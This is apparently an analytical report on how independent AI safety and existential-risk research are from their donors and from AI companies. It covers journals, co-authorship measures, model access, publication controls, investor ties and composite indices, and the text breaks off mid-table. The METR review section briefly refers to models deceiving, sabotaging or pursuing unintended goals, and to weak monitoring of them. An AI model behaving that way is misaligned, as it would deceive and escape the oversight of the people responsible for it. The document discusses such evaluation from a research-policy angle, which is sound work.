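Forums such as LessWrong are fast, and a popular post can attract very thorough criticism. The Alignment Journal's editors complain that other work there often gets no deep expert review, and that universities give people little credit for commenting. A nonprofit researcher who hopes to move to a university therefore can't rely on a good reputation on LessWrong. Donors could decide whether the forums stay open, though they don't decide which posts readers vote for.

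### A journal for alignment research

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2026 the Alignment Journal began inviting papers on alignment theory, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Eight senior editors control all its scholarly decisions, including who joins or leaves their board. They include academics at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and senior researchers at the nonprofits ALTER and Timaeus.

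The journal's funding is less independent of the field's donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller sum. The journal's legal sponsor, Principles of Intelligence, also runs the PIBBSS Fellowship, and PIBBSS applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025.

In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), admit that funders will influence how the journal develops. In the discussion below the announcement, one organiser said that money from AI companies would probably not be worth the risk of bias. But he would consider personal donations from the companies' employees, and eventually wanted a range of funders as broad as arXiv's.

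A donor would find it hard to make the journal's eight editors accept a bad paper. The donor could more easily stop paying, and the journal will be expensive to run. It plans to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000, for a total of about $3,000 per paper. One proposed scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles for an excellent review and adds $100 for each week the review is early. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600.

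If the journal reviewed 100 papers a year, it would need about $300,000 for reviewers alone, and it doesn't intend to charge authors. *Quantum*, a physics journal, relies on volunteers and on fees of about $700, which authors can easily have waived, so a donor would have much less power to close it.

The editors worry that paying reviewers could look to other academics like "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". Payment might still make the journal's judgements more independent, because the editors want many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and a busy statistician with no interest in AI safety may need a reason to spend two days on a paper about it. But some people can't accept the money, including most staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who could be well placed to review work from outside the institute.

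Authors must post their papers publicly before submitting them, so the editors can't hide a finding by rejecting it. The editors also invite refutations of published results and proofs that failed for an interesting reason. But they want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. They will usually reject tests of AI models that add nothing to theory, and for now they are unlikely to consider work on governance. Much AI safety research will therefore still need other places to publish.

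One of the Alignment Journal's aims is to help outsiders, including funders, see which results are best. If donors came to trust its verdicts, researchers would have more influence over what counts as good work. That influence would depend partly on how the journal awards honours. The editors are considering prizes such as paper of the year, but they note that if prizes carried most of the prestige, authors would have less chance to challenge the decisions that mattered most.

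### A society with a wider membership

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the closest thing AI safety has to a learned society. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group whose director sits on IASEAI's council, the computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired the association's steering committee, which first met in 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. Universities can join through their research centres, as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has done.

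IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second conference drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, Forbes reported in *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. A meeting of that size gives researchers a chance to build a reputation among people who don't share their employer or main donor.

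But one donor, the Future of Life Institute, has given the association a lot of money. The institute recommended $1.85 million in general support in a February 2025 grant notice and another $1.95 million in a July 2026 notice. Both the institute and IASEAI campaign on AI policy. IASEAI's first conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

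Many learned societies lobby governments, and the institute may support the association because they share an opinion about AI policy. The arrangement is more troubling if a researcher who disagrees with the campaign has no say in it. Members' control depends on who chooses the council and whether the association could operate on membership fees alone.

### Measuring how closed a field is

Citations give a rough idea of whether researchers pay attention to people outside their field. One common measure is the E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern proposed in 1988 for studying friendships within organisations. If *E* is the number of external links and *I* the number of internal links, then:

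E-I index = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

The index runs from −1, when every link is internal, to +1, when every link is external. Suppose a field's papers contain 100 citations, 20 to outside work and 80 to the field's own. The index is then (20 − 80) / 100, or −0.6.

A large field will have many internal links even if its members choose at random, so many internal links don't by themselves show that a field is insular. *Categorical attribute based centrality* (Everett and Borgatti, 2012) gives an example with 75 possible pairs of people, 50 within the same group and 25 across groups. Ten of the internal pairs and five of the external pairs are linked. The index is −0.33, even though a fifth of each kind of pair is linked and people show no preference for their own group.

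If a field produced a share *s* of all the papers its researchers could have cited, random citation would give an index of 1 − 2*s*. A field that produced 5 per cent of those papers should therefore score +0.9 by chance, and a score of −0.6 would be a sign of extreme insularity. But a field that produced 80 per cent of them should score −0.6 by chance.

It is difficult to decide which papers the researchers could have cited. For a paper on deception by AI models, the pool could be all of machine learning, of which AI safety is a small part, or only earlier work on deception, of which it may be the largest part. The same citations could make the field look closed or open, depending on the pool. Niezink (2025), in *The E-I index uncovered*, warns that researchers often misinterpret significance tests on the index, and stresses that they need to choose the right reference value.

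The index will also fall as a field grows. If the field's share of the papers rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the value expected by chance drops from +0.9 to +0.6, even if researchers remain just as interested in outside work.

Grouping authors by their main funder would be more useful for studying independence from donors than grouping them by field. Eighty internal citations could connect researchers with many different funders, while twenty external ones could all go to another field that the same donor supports.

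### What co-authorship shows about AI safety

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as biased decisions and accountability for them. AI ethics researchers are an obvious source of outside criticism because some of them argue that AI safety's concern with speculative catastrophes draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming.

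The study started with 102,329 conference papers and selected the relevant ones using keywords and then a language model. It classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 83.1 per cent of its links were between people in the same camp, which is an E-I index of about −0.66. The separation is much too large to be due to chance, because the two camps are similar in size and random pairing would put only about half of the links within a camp, giving an index close to zero.

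The divide between the two camps may still be exaggerated. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were mixed, yet the study's percentages add up only if every link is between authors who each belong to one of the two camps. The calculation must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. Leaving them out would have ignored many of the people most likely to work with both camps, although a single keyword could make an author mixed, so some of them may have had little to do with the other camp.

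Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. The share of safety-ethics pairs within five steps is better evidence of distance, at only 16.9 per cent compared with 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

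These results don't show that AI safety researchers avoid criticism, because people usually choose co-authors who have useful skills and broadly agree with them. A critic can do more for a field's independence as a referee than as a co-author. Conference reviewing is usually anonymous, and co-authorship data can't show how often critics referee the field's papers.

There is less evidence about existential-risk studies. Jehn and colleagues found at least some overlap in references between all ten clusters, but this measures the field's cohesion rather than how much it learns from outsiders. They consider the field partly isolated. For example, research on nuclear war has a long history but didn't form its own cluster, probably because its authors rarely use the newer field's vocabulary. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in two of the clusters, on foundational questions and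 on food security.

### Whether a field should have its own journal

The members of that small group might referee one another's papers in a journal of existential risk, which is a good reason to hesitate before founding one. Jehn and colleagues would like a free, open journal that made the research easier to find, but they accept that the field may be too small for one. They also see a case for publishing in other fields' journals to build connections. The field produces about 150 documents a year, so a journal that published 40 papers a year would need more than a quarter of them, and other disciplines would see less of the field's work.

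General journals and conferences are usually a harder test of independence, because their reviewers have less to gain from agreeing with the field. If a paper on AI deception persuades three machine-learning researchers who think the subject is overblown, its evidence is probably good. But the reviewers may check only the experiment and its statistics, without deciding whether deception is likely to cause a catastrophe, which is the claim that donors and critics care about most.

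Rejection is also hard to interpret. The Alignment Journal's editors think that machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term performance gains and that their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. If so, a conference could reject a careful theoretical paper because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. Its author might then turn to a forum or a sympathetic donor, even though nobody had found a mistake in the paper.

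Specialist referees may also know about problems that a general referee would miss. Jehn and colleagues cite two reviews that criticise existential-risk researchers for often using flawed methods of estimating probabilities when better ones exist. A specialist journal could require the better methods, but it could also publish the same mistakes for years if its referees had all learned the flawed ones.

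A specialist journal is less of a risk for AI safety than for existential-risk research, because AI safety produces far more papers and most of them will presumably keep going to general conferences. Existential-risk researchers could get some of the benefits without founding a journal. Jehn and colleagues suggest a curated collection of preprints, or services such as The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of papers without publishing the papers itself. Researchers could then find one another's work in one place and still submit their own papers to climate or philosophy journals.

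## Dependence on AI companies for jobs, models and computing power

Much AI safety research studies products owned by a handful of companies, and researchers who can't access those products can't run their experiments, however fairly their work is reviewed. A list of grants doesn't show this dependence. Suppose ten foundations each supply a tenth of the field's grants. The field could survive losing any one of them. But if the grantees' experiments are split evenly among models from three companies, any one company could halt a third of them by closing some accounts. A list of grants also omits the salaries of safety researchers who work at AI companies.

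AI companies employ researchers, decide who may examine their models, supply computing power, and control what their staff (and sometimes outside testers) may publish. Each of these suggests something to count:

| What the company controls | What one could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Share of safety papers written mostly by company staff | Academics with company grants or consulting work |
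| Access to models | Share of outside tests in which testers saw more than the model's answers, and how many days they had | Tests that nobody announces |
| Computing power | Share of papers that use company credits, or models that run only on a company's machines | Credits that authors don't acknowledge |
| Permission to publish | Share of announced studies that appear, and how long they take | Studies that researchers never dared to start |

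### Company authors and company money

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside references that a for-profit AI company published, or that have more than half their authors at such a company. Counting the asterisks would be an easy way to start measuring company authorship, and would give a rough estimate of how much of the cited evidence comes from companies. But the count would leave out a paper with five company authors out of ten, or a professor's paper that a company paid for.

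*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used funding acknowledgements to identify industry funding in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. An earlier study that it cites looked at authors' financial ties instead, and found that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with ties to a big technology company. The two studies covered different papers, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure hidden funding. Their methods also differ, and a scholar who held a company fellowship last year would count in the earlier study but probably not in the 2025 one.

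Companies' work is also widely cited. Universities wrote more of the safety papers covered by *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for theirs than any of the six universities in the study. In generative AI research as a whole, the study's five companies wrote under a third of the papers but received about 60 per cent of the citations. This may be partly because other researchers have to cite the models they use.

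Companies also have reasons to prefer some safety topics to others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 about understanding what happens inside a model. None was mainly about the dangers of several AI systems interacting or limiting the harm from a model with goals its developer didn't intend.

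Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. Delaney and colleagues expect research on topics with little commercial benefit, such as interacting AI systems, to progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities support it. Their count can't include research that the companies kept private.

University researchers also neglect some topics. *Real-World Gaps* searched for papers on high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. These made up only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers. The gap was wider on misinformation, with the equivalent of eight company papers and 53 university papers. Working for a company may make some topics less attractive, but it can't be the only reason researchers neglect them.

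A company can also lose interest in safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AI as capable as humans, and that only about 16 remained. Researchers who quit often join another AI company, so they still depend on the industry. According to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026), 60 per cent of the people who left Google DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

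### Access to models

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers. At the lowest level, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, but they learn little about how the company built it. At the middle level, they can also see part of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information about it. At the highest level, they can inspect all of the internal workings, retrain the model and read comprehensive documentation.

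Some testers get more than 20 working days with a model, but Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In so little time, testers can't easily repeat a surprising result or design a test for the specific model. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and the company can then truthfully announce that outside testers found nothing.

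*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers get this access. Several of its authors work at METR or Apollo, so they know the testing business firsthand and stand to gain from its growth. Companies usually take part voluntarily and negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each tester, covering what the tester may examine and publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, which makes it hard for others to count the tests or compare their terms.

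A tester who wants access to a company's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Grant applicants who know what a donor likes have a similar incentive to please, but if one foundation rejects their project, another might fund it, whereas only Anthropic can let someone examine an unreleased Claude model.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has tried to remove the financial part of this pressure. It told Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said that its practice was generally much stricter than this, and that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Other nonprofits have different rules. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI, MIRI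 and the Center for AI Safety had no published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from those companies' employees. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

METR still relies on the companies to share information with it. It commented on Anthropic's pilot report about the risk of sabotage by two earlier Claude models, and in October 2026 it published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

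METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Special access made METR more critical in this case. Anthropic had shown it examples withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

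This is good evidence that a group can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the review doesn't show how the company would treat a reviewer who judged the risk to be high. Readers also can't check the withheld examples and have to trust METR's reading of them. Even a few records of whether reviewers who publish harsh findings get the same access next time would be better evidence about independence than a long list of reviews.

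Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries, people start to doubt an auditor's independence when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and few companies build frontier models. Payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy might avoid this problem, although Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work. For now, philanthropy funds much of the outside testing of AI models, so testers who refuse company money tend to depend more on the donors who dominate AI safety funding.

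### Computing power

Academics can study many models without a company's permission, but they often lack the computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (GPUs) at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

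Companies offer credits to researchers who lack computing power, as Thinking Machines Lab did in August 2026. The credits usually work only on one company's platform, whereas a donated GPU can run any model that fits on it. Critics including Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) have warned that this kind of help could tie researchers to the company that provides it.

In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large AI models. Papers that acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This was partly because researchers with credits used larger models.

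The evidence for lock-in is fairly weak, though. Among the 61,689 papers with complete data on authors' countries, the difference shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and the study covered science in general.

A more worrying change is researchers' growing use of models that run on companies' servers, which a count of authors would miss. In computer science, the share of these papers with a company co-author fell from 19.2 per cent in 2018–2022 to 9.1 per cent in 2023–2025, which on its own suggests that academics were becoming more independent. But across all subjects, among papers that used or built on a model, the share working with open-weight models fell from 95.8 to 91.8 per cent. Researchers who use a model on a company's servers can't inspect it or be sure of running the same version next year.

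Counting GPUs would also miss this. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) notes that a study may use a great deal of computing power through a company's interface while its authors report no hardware of their own. It also finds that most highly cited papers at leading language-processing conferences did not come from the groups reporting the most GPU power. Academics can therefore do influential work on modest machines, at least on some topics.

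Public computing would make researchers less dependent on company credits, but it wouldn't give them access to a model that its owner keeps private. The pilot of America's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

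### Permission to publish

Company researchers usually need approval before they publish. In 2020 Google added an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", including bias in its own services, according to a Reuters story republished by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google DeepMind later introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, as the Financial Times first reported in April 2025.

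Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also complained when he resigned in October 2024 that he found it difficult to publish on everything he cared about, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He went on to lead the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports allegations that the company has become more guarded about negative findings on AI's economic effects and that at least two employees quit over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR. These allegations come from people who left and concern economics more than safety, but company managers approve both kinds of paper.

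A company can mislead readers even if everything it publishes is true. Suppose it tests 20 safeguards, none of which works, and counts a result as significant if there was at most a 5 per cent chance of getting it by luck. On average, one safeguard will seem to work. If the company publishes only that test, readers will see what looks like sound evidence for a safeguard that doesn't work.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, suspect that something similar happens in research on social media. Facebook employees reported in a paper that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on measures that had failed, though some presumably had.

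Companies could largely settle this question by announcing each safety study before they knew its result. Outsiders could then count how many studies were published and how long publication took. Delaney and colleagues give several innocent reasons for keeping work private: it might help attackers get round a safeguard, it might help a competitor build a better product, or nobody may have had time to write it up. A company with a good reason could publish a short notice that a study had finished and explain in general terms why it was withholding the details.

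### Why companies say the work belongs with them

The companies' best argument is that research on the most capable models requires access to those models, which the companies have. Their staff can examine a model during training, compare it with earlier versions and get a flaw fixed before release. The companies also have records of how millions of people use their products. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* doubted the rigour and neutrality of company research, but interviewees also saw great value in the companies' data and the quality of their researchers.

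Opening a model to outsiders also carries risks. Someone who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible words may be able to work out parts of its design. Testers who work for several companies could accidentally carry secrets between them, and supervising testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could probably manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Software that would let testers study a model without being able to copy it is less mature. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

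The argument applies to some topics more than others. Researchers can't find out how much a new model would help a would-be hacker by testing last year's model. But Delaney and colleagues point out that better techniques for studying how models work internally don't require the largest models, and a mathematician proving theorems about alignment may need no model at all. When researchers do need a company's newest model, that is a reason to let them work with the company, but not a reason to let the company choose the testers and approve their conclusions.

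### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some donors have invested in the companies their grantees study, and three of AI safety's biggest donors have backed Anthropic. Its first funding round raised $124 million in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to the EA Forum. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX later invested $500 million. After FTX went bankrupt, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers, Fortune (2025) reports.

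Donors also have personal ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its policy for managing risks from its models.

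Shareholders may avoid funding anyone who might cost the company money, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. The publication Transformer expects little of the money from sales of Anthropic shares to go to PauseAI and MIRI, and more to go to groups whose work makes the company look responsible.

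Owning shares in an AI company could also make a donor more willing to fund criticism of AI companies. A donor embarrassed by an investment might support the company's critics to show that the investment hasn't influenced him. Someone who owns part of one company might pay for research that makes its rivals look careless. Warnings that AI will soon be extremely powerful could also raise the price of the shares.

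Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, but his giving doesn't fit well with the worry that such donors will make safety research friendlier to the company. His 2025 funding round recommended money for MIRI, one of the groups that Transformer expects to lose out. It also recommended money for METR, so METR's rule against company money doesn't exclude every Anthropic investor. METR criticized Anthropic harshly a year later, which suggests that the money didn't soften its review, though one review isn't enough to be sure.

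There is also a reasonable argument for holding the shares. They will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when the world will most need safety research. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money might arrive too late.

Intermediaries will make these interests harder to trace. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and is likely to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. If an Anthropic employee gives through Coefficient, a grant list may name only Coefficient as the funder. A better indicator would be the share of a field's grants that originally came from people with direct holdings in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' financial stakes, and donors could keep a similar register.

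Existential-risk research outside AI depends little on AI companies for jobs, models or computing power. A scientist who models nuclear winter doesn't need an AI company's permission for her research, and no AI company can delay her paper unless she works for one. AI companies could affect her work mainly through her funding, if her donors' wealth depends on AI shares.

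## Combining the indicators into one assessment

Deciding which of two research fields is more independent requires weighing funding against access to models, and also taking account of jobs, training and journals. Scoring each indicator and averaging the scores can't give a result better than the indicators themselves.

### Whether a number tracks independence

An indicator is valid if it rises and falls with the thing it stands for. Economists have tested this for central banks, many of which gained legal independence from the 1980s onwards so that politicians couldn't use monetary policy to win elections. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, collected data on 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used each new governor's career and personal ties, press coverage, and a survey answered by 262 economists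 to judge how close the governor was to the government.

The laws became much stronger over the period, but the appointments did not become more independent, so anyone who measured only the laws would have wrongly reported steady progress. Where a central bank also controlled monetary policy, laws intended to protect its governor from politicians were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues suspect a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control turn to another.

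In a research field, a donor whose share of the funding fell from 80 to 40 per cent could likewise keep much of its influence by helping to choose the directors of the main institutes. An index of funding would still show a large improvement. Assessors could detect this influence by recording each new director's ties to the largest donors on appointment and asking academics outside the field how independent the director seemed.

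Ioannidou and colleagues also found that their index correlated with existing measures of how independently central banks had behaved in practice. A similar check for research would be to see whether institutes with good scores coped better when a funder later left. Large funders rarely leave, so it could take many years to collect enough cases.

### Whether two people would get the same number

An indicator is reliable if two people who work separately from the same records get about the same figure. Indices of central bank independence have had trouble with this. In *Measuring Central Bank Independence*, Mangano (1997) examined the two that economists used most and found that their makers often interpreted the same laws differently. The choice of criteria also made a big difference, while the weights hardly mattered. He then used the rankings from various indices to test the supposed benefits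 of independence for inflation and growth, and as many as 87.5 per cent of the relationships weren't statistically significant.

Newer work is more encouraging. Garriga's *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023, and its coding is generally consistent with earlier research. But central bank laws are public, while many of the contracts and grant agreements that matter for a research field are private, so people measuring the field's independence will have to guess more.

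Simple agreement rates can also be misleading. Suppose two people sort the same 100 jobs into permanent and temporary ones, and each marks 20 as permanent. If they agree about 80 jobs, that is only 12 more than the 68 or so expected by chance, and only 10 jobs are on both lists of permanent posts. They need a written rule for hard cases, such as a job with no end date at a centre that the university could close.

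Missing records can also bias the assessment. Garriga found that the countries absent from earlier datasets tended to have less independent central banks. Similarly, a nonprofit that depends on one donor may be less willing to publish a list of its funders. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) gives the example of rich households that don't report their incomes, and warns that no statistical test can detect this kind of pattern. Filling the gaps with the average of the nonprofits that did publish could make the field look more independent than it is, so it would be safer to show how much is unknown.

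### Putting unlike things on one scale

A composite indicator combines several indicators into a single index, so its makers have to convert figures for money, jobs and papers to a common scale. They often rank the cases on each indicator, or score the lowest 0 and the highest 1. Neither method is much use with only two fields, because the results would be the same whether the gap between the fields was tiny or enormous.

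The OECD handbook also describes scoring each case by its distance from a reference case. If 12 per cent of researchers in the field being assessed have permanent posts, and 24 per cent do in the comparison field, the assessed field scores 0.5. The comparison field should be of similar age and size and do similar work. For AI safety it could be another fast-growing branch of machine learning, and for existential-risk studies another small subject based in interdisciplinary centres. Several comparison fields would be better than one, because a single field might itself depend on a few funders.

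Scoring existential-risk studies and AI safety against separate comparison fields makes it harder to compare the two directly. Both could score 0.5 and still have very different shares of permanent posts, because each score is relative to a different field.

Funding concentration also has to be converted into a score. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of funders' squared shares, falls as funding spreads out, so an obvious score is 1 minus the HHI. Going from two equal funders to four raises this score from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. A simple count of funders would double both times. The smaller gain from ten to twenty seems right, because a field with ten equal funders could already survive the loss of any one of them fairly easily.

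All weights are value judgements, as the handbook stresses, including equal ones. If an index has three indicators about funding and one about journals, equal weights make funding three-quarters of the result. The handbook applies five weighting methods to a United Nations index of technology in 23 countries. Finland comes first or joint first every time, but Norway ranges from fifth to sixteenth. Mangano's finding that weights hardly mattered for central banks therefore may not hold elsewhere. The makers of an index should recalculate it with many plausible sets of weights and publish the range of results.

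Another option is to ask experts to divide 100 points among the indicators by importance. Many of the obvious experts will have grants from the donors whose influence the index should measure, so people from other fields should also take part.

### How the choice of average changes the result

Here are two invented fields with scores from 0 to 1 on four indicators, where a higher score means more independence:

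| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of funding | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Permanent posts | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Independent review | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Access to models | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **0.50** | **0.49** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.46** | **0.49** |
| **Lowest score** | **0.20** | **0.45** |

Field A has a slightly higher ordinary (arithmetic) mean, but Field B has a higher geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. One very low score lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

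With the geometric mean, raising a low score is also more worthwhile than raising a higher one. If A raised its funding score from 0.20 to 0.30, its geometric mean would rise from 0.46 to 0.50. If it instead raised one of its other scores from 0.60 to 0.70, its geometric mean would reach only 0.47. The arithmetic mean would rise by the same amount either way.

The lowest score is the right one to use for people who think that a single point of control is enough to destroy a field's independence. The geometric mean fits their view better than the arithmetic mean does, but it still lets strengths make up for a severe weakness. If A raised its three other scores from 0.60 to 0.66, it would overtake B again, even though its main donor would have as much power as before.

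The OECD handbook also says that neither mean is suitable when a gain in one area can't make up for a loss in another. It suggests methods that compare cases on each indicator and count the indicators on which each case does better. But here that count would put A ahead by three to one without accounting for how far behind A is on funding.

A single point of control may be enough to compromise independence, depending on whether other strengths can compensate for it. Secure jobs partly make up for concentrated funding, but if a model's owner withdraws access, neither secure jobs nor a good journal can replace it.

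Weaknesses can also make one another worse, and an arithmetic mean doesn't account for this. The handbook cites laboratory experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Short contracts and a dominant donor probably combine in a similar way. A researcher with both could lose her income through one decision by the donor and have little hope of replacing it.

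Using the lowest score as the overall result also has serious drawbacks. A single bad measurement can determine the result, and improving on any other indicator doesn't raise it. If we scored funding as 1 minus the HHI, a field funded by a single irrevocable endowment would score 0, so its geometric mean and its lowest score would both be 0.

### How people could game the score

Once a score affects a field's reputation, people have a reason to raise it without making the field more independent. Suppose one donor gives 80 per cent of a field's money and two others give 10 per cent each. The HHI is 0.66. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal funders that would make the money just as concentrated, here about 1.5. If the largest donor divides its giving equally among four funds with different names, the HHI falls to 0.18, equivalent to about 5.6 equal funders, even though the same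 donor still provides 80 per cent of the money.

American tax law faces a similar problem. Charities with broad public support face fewer restrictions than private foundations, which typically have one or a few donors. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The law firm Adler & Colvin (2017) gives the example of a charity with one donor, which is a private foundation if the donor pays it directly but counts as a public charity if the same money comes through a donor-advised fund.

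The US Internal Revenue Service announced in *Notice 2017-73* (2017) that it was considering rules to stop donors from using donor-advised funds to avoid the restrictions on private foundations. It proposed to treat money from these funds as coming from the original donor when measuring a charity's public support. Charities would also have to treat all anonymous gifts as coming from one person, according to the law firm Withers. The Council on Foundations objected that the proposal was too broad, would create a lot of paperwork and would discourage support for many charities.

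People measuring a research field could use both tax rules. They could also publish a second figure that counts each anonymous gift as if it came from a different donor, because treating all anonymous donors as one person might exaggerate how concentrated funding is. The true figure would lie between the two.

However, splitting the money can help researchers if the four funds have separate panels that are free to disagree. It would therefore help to calculate funding concentration twice, once by original donor and once by whoever chooses the grants.

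A donor could also pay for a new journal. If the indicator only records whether a field has its own journal, this would change it from no to yes, perhaps without the donor intending to game it. It would be more useful to ask who appoints the editors and how long the journal could last without its largest funder. Whether it publishes good papers that contradict the funder's views would be much harder to fake. But two people might disagree about which papers those were, so making an indicator harder to game can also make it less reliable.

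### A single score or a profile

A profile reports each indicator separately, so it shows large differences that a single score can hide. In the handbook's technology example, Finland scores 74 out of 100 overall and Japan 70. But Finland scores 19 on patents to Japan's 100, and 100 on university enrolment in science and engineering to Japan's 36. The case for a single score is that it's easier to understand and more likely to attract press coverage.

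A profile seems better than a single score for research fields. Ranking two fields has little practical use, whereas someone deciding whether to pay for permanent posts or a journal needs to know where a field is weak. In a short guide, the European Commission advises index-makers to consider how far to aggregate, and here they could reasonably stop at one or two figures for each kind of dependence.

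The drawback is that people can quote whichever figure suits them. Compilers can also quietly drop an awkward one, so they should publish the list of figures and the definitions before they collect the data. A yearly profile of either field could contain the following:

| Part of the profile | What to report | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
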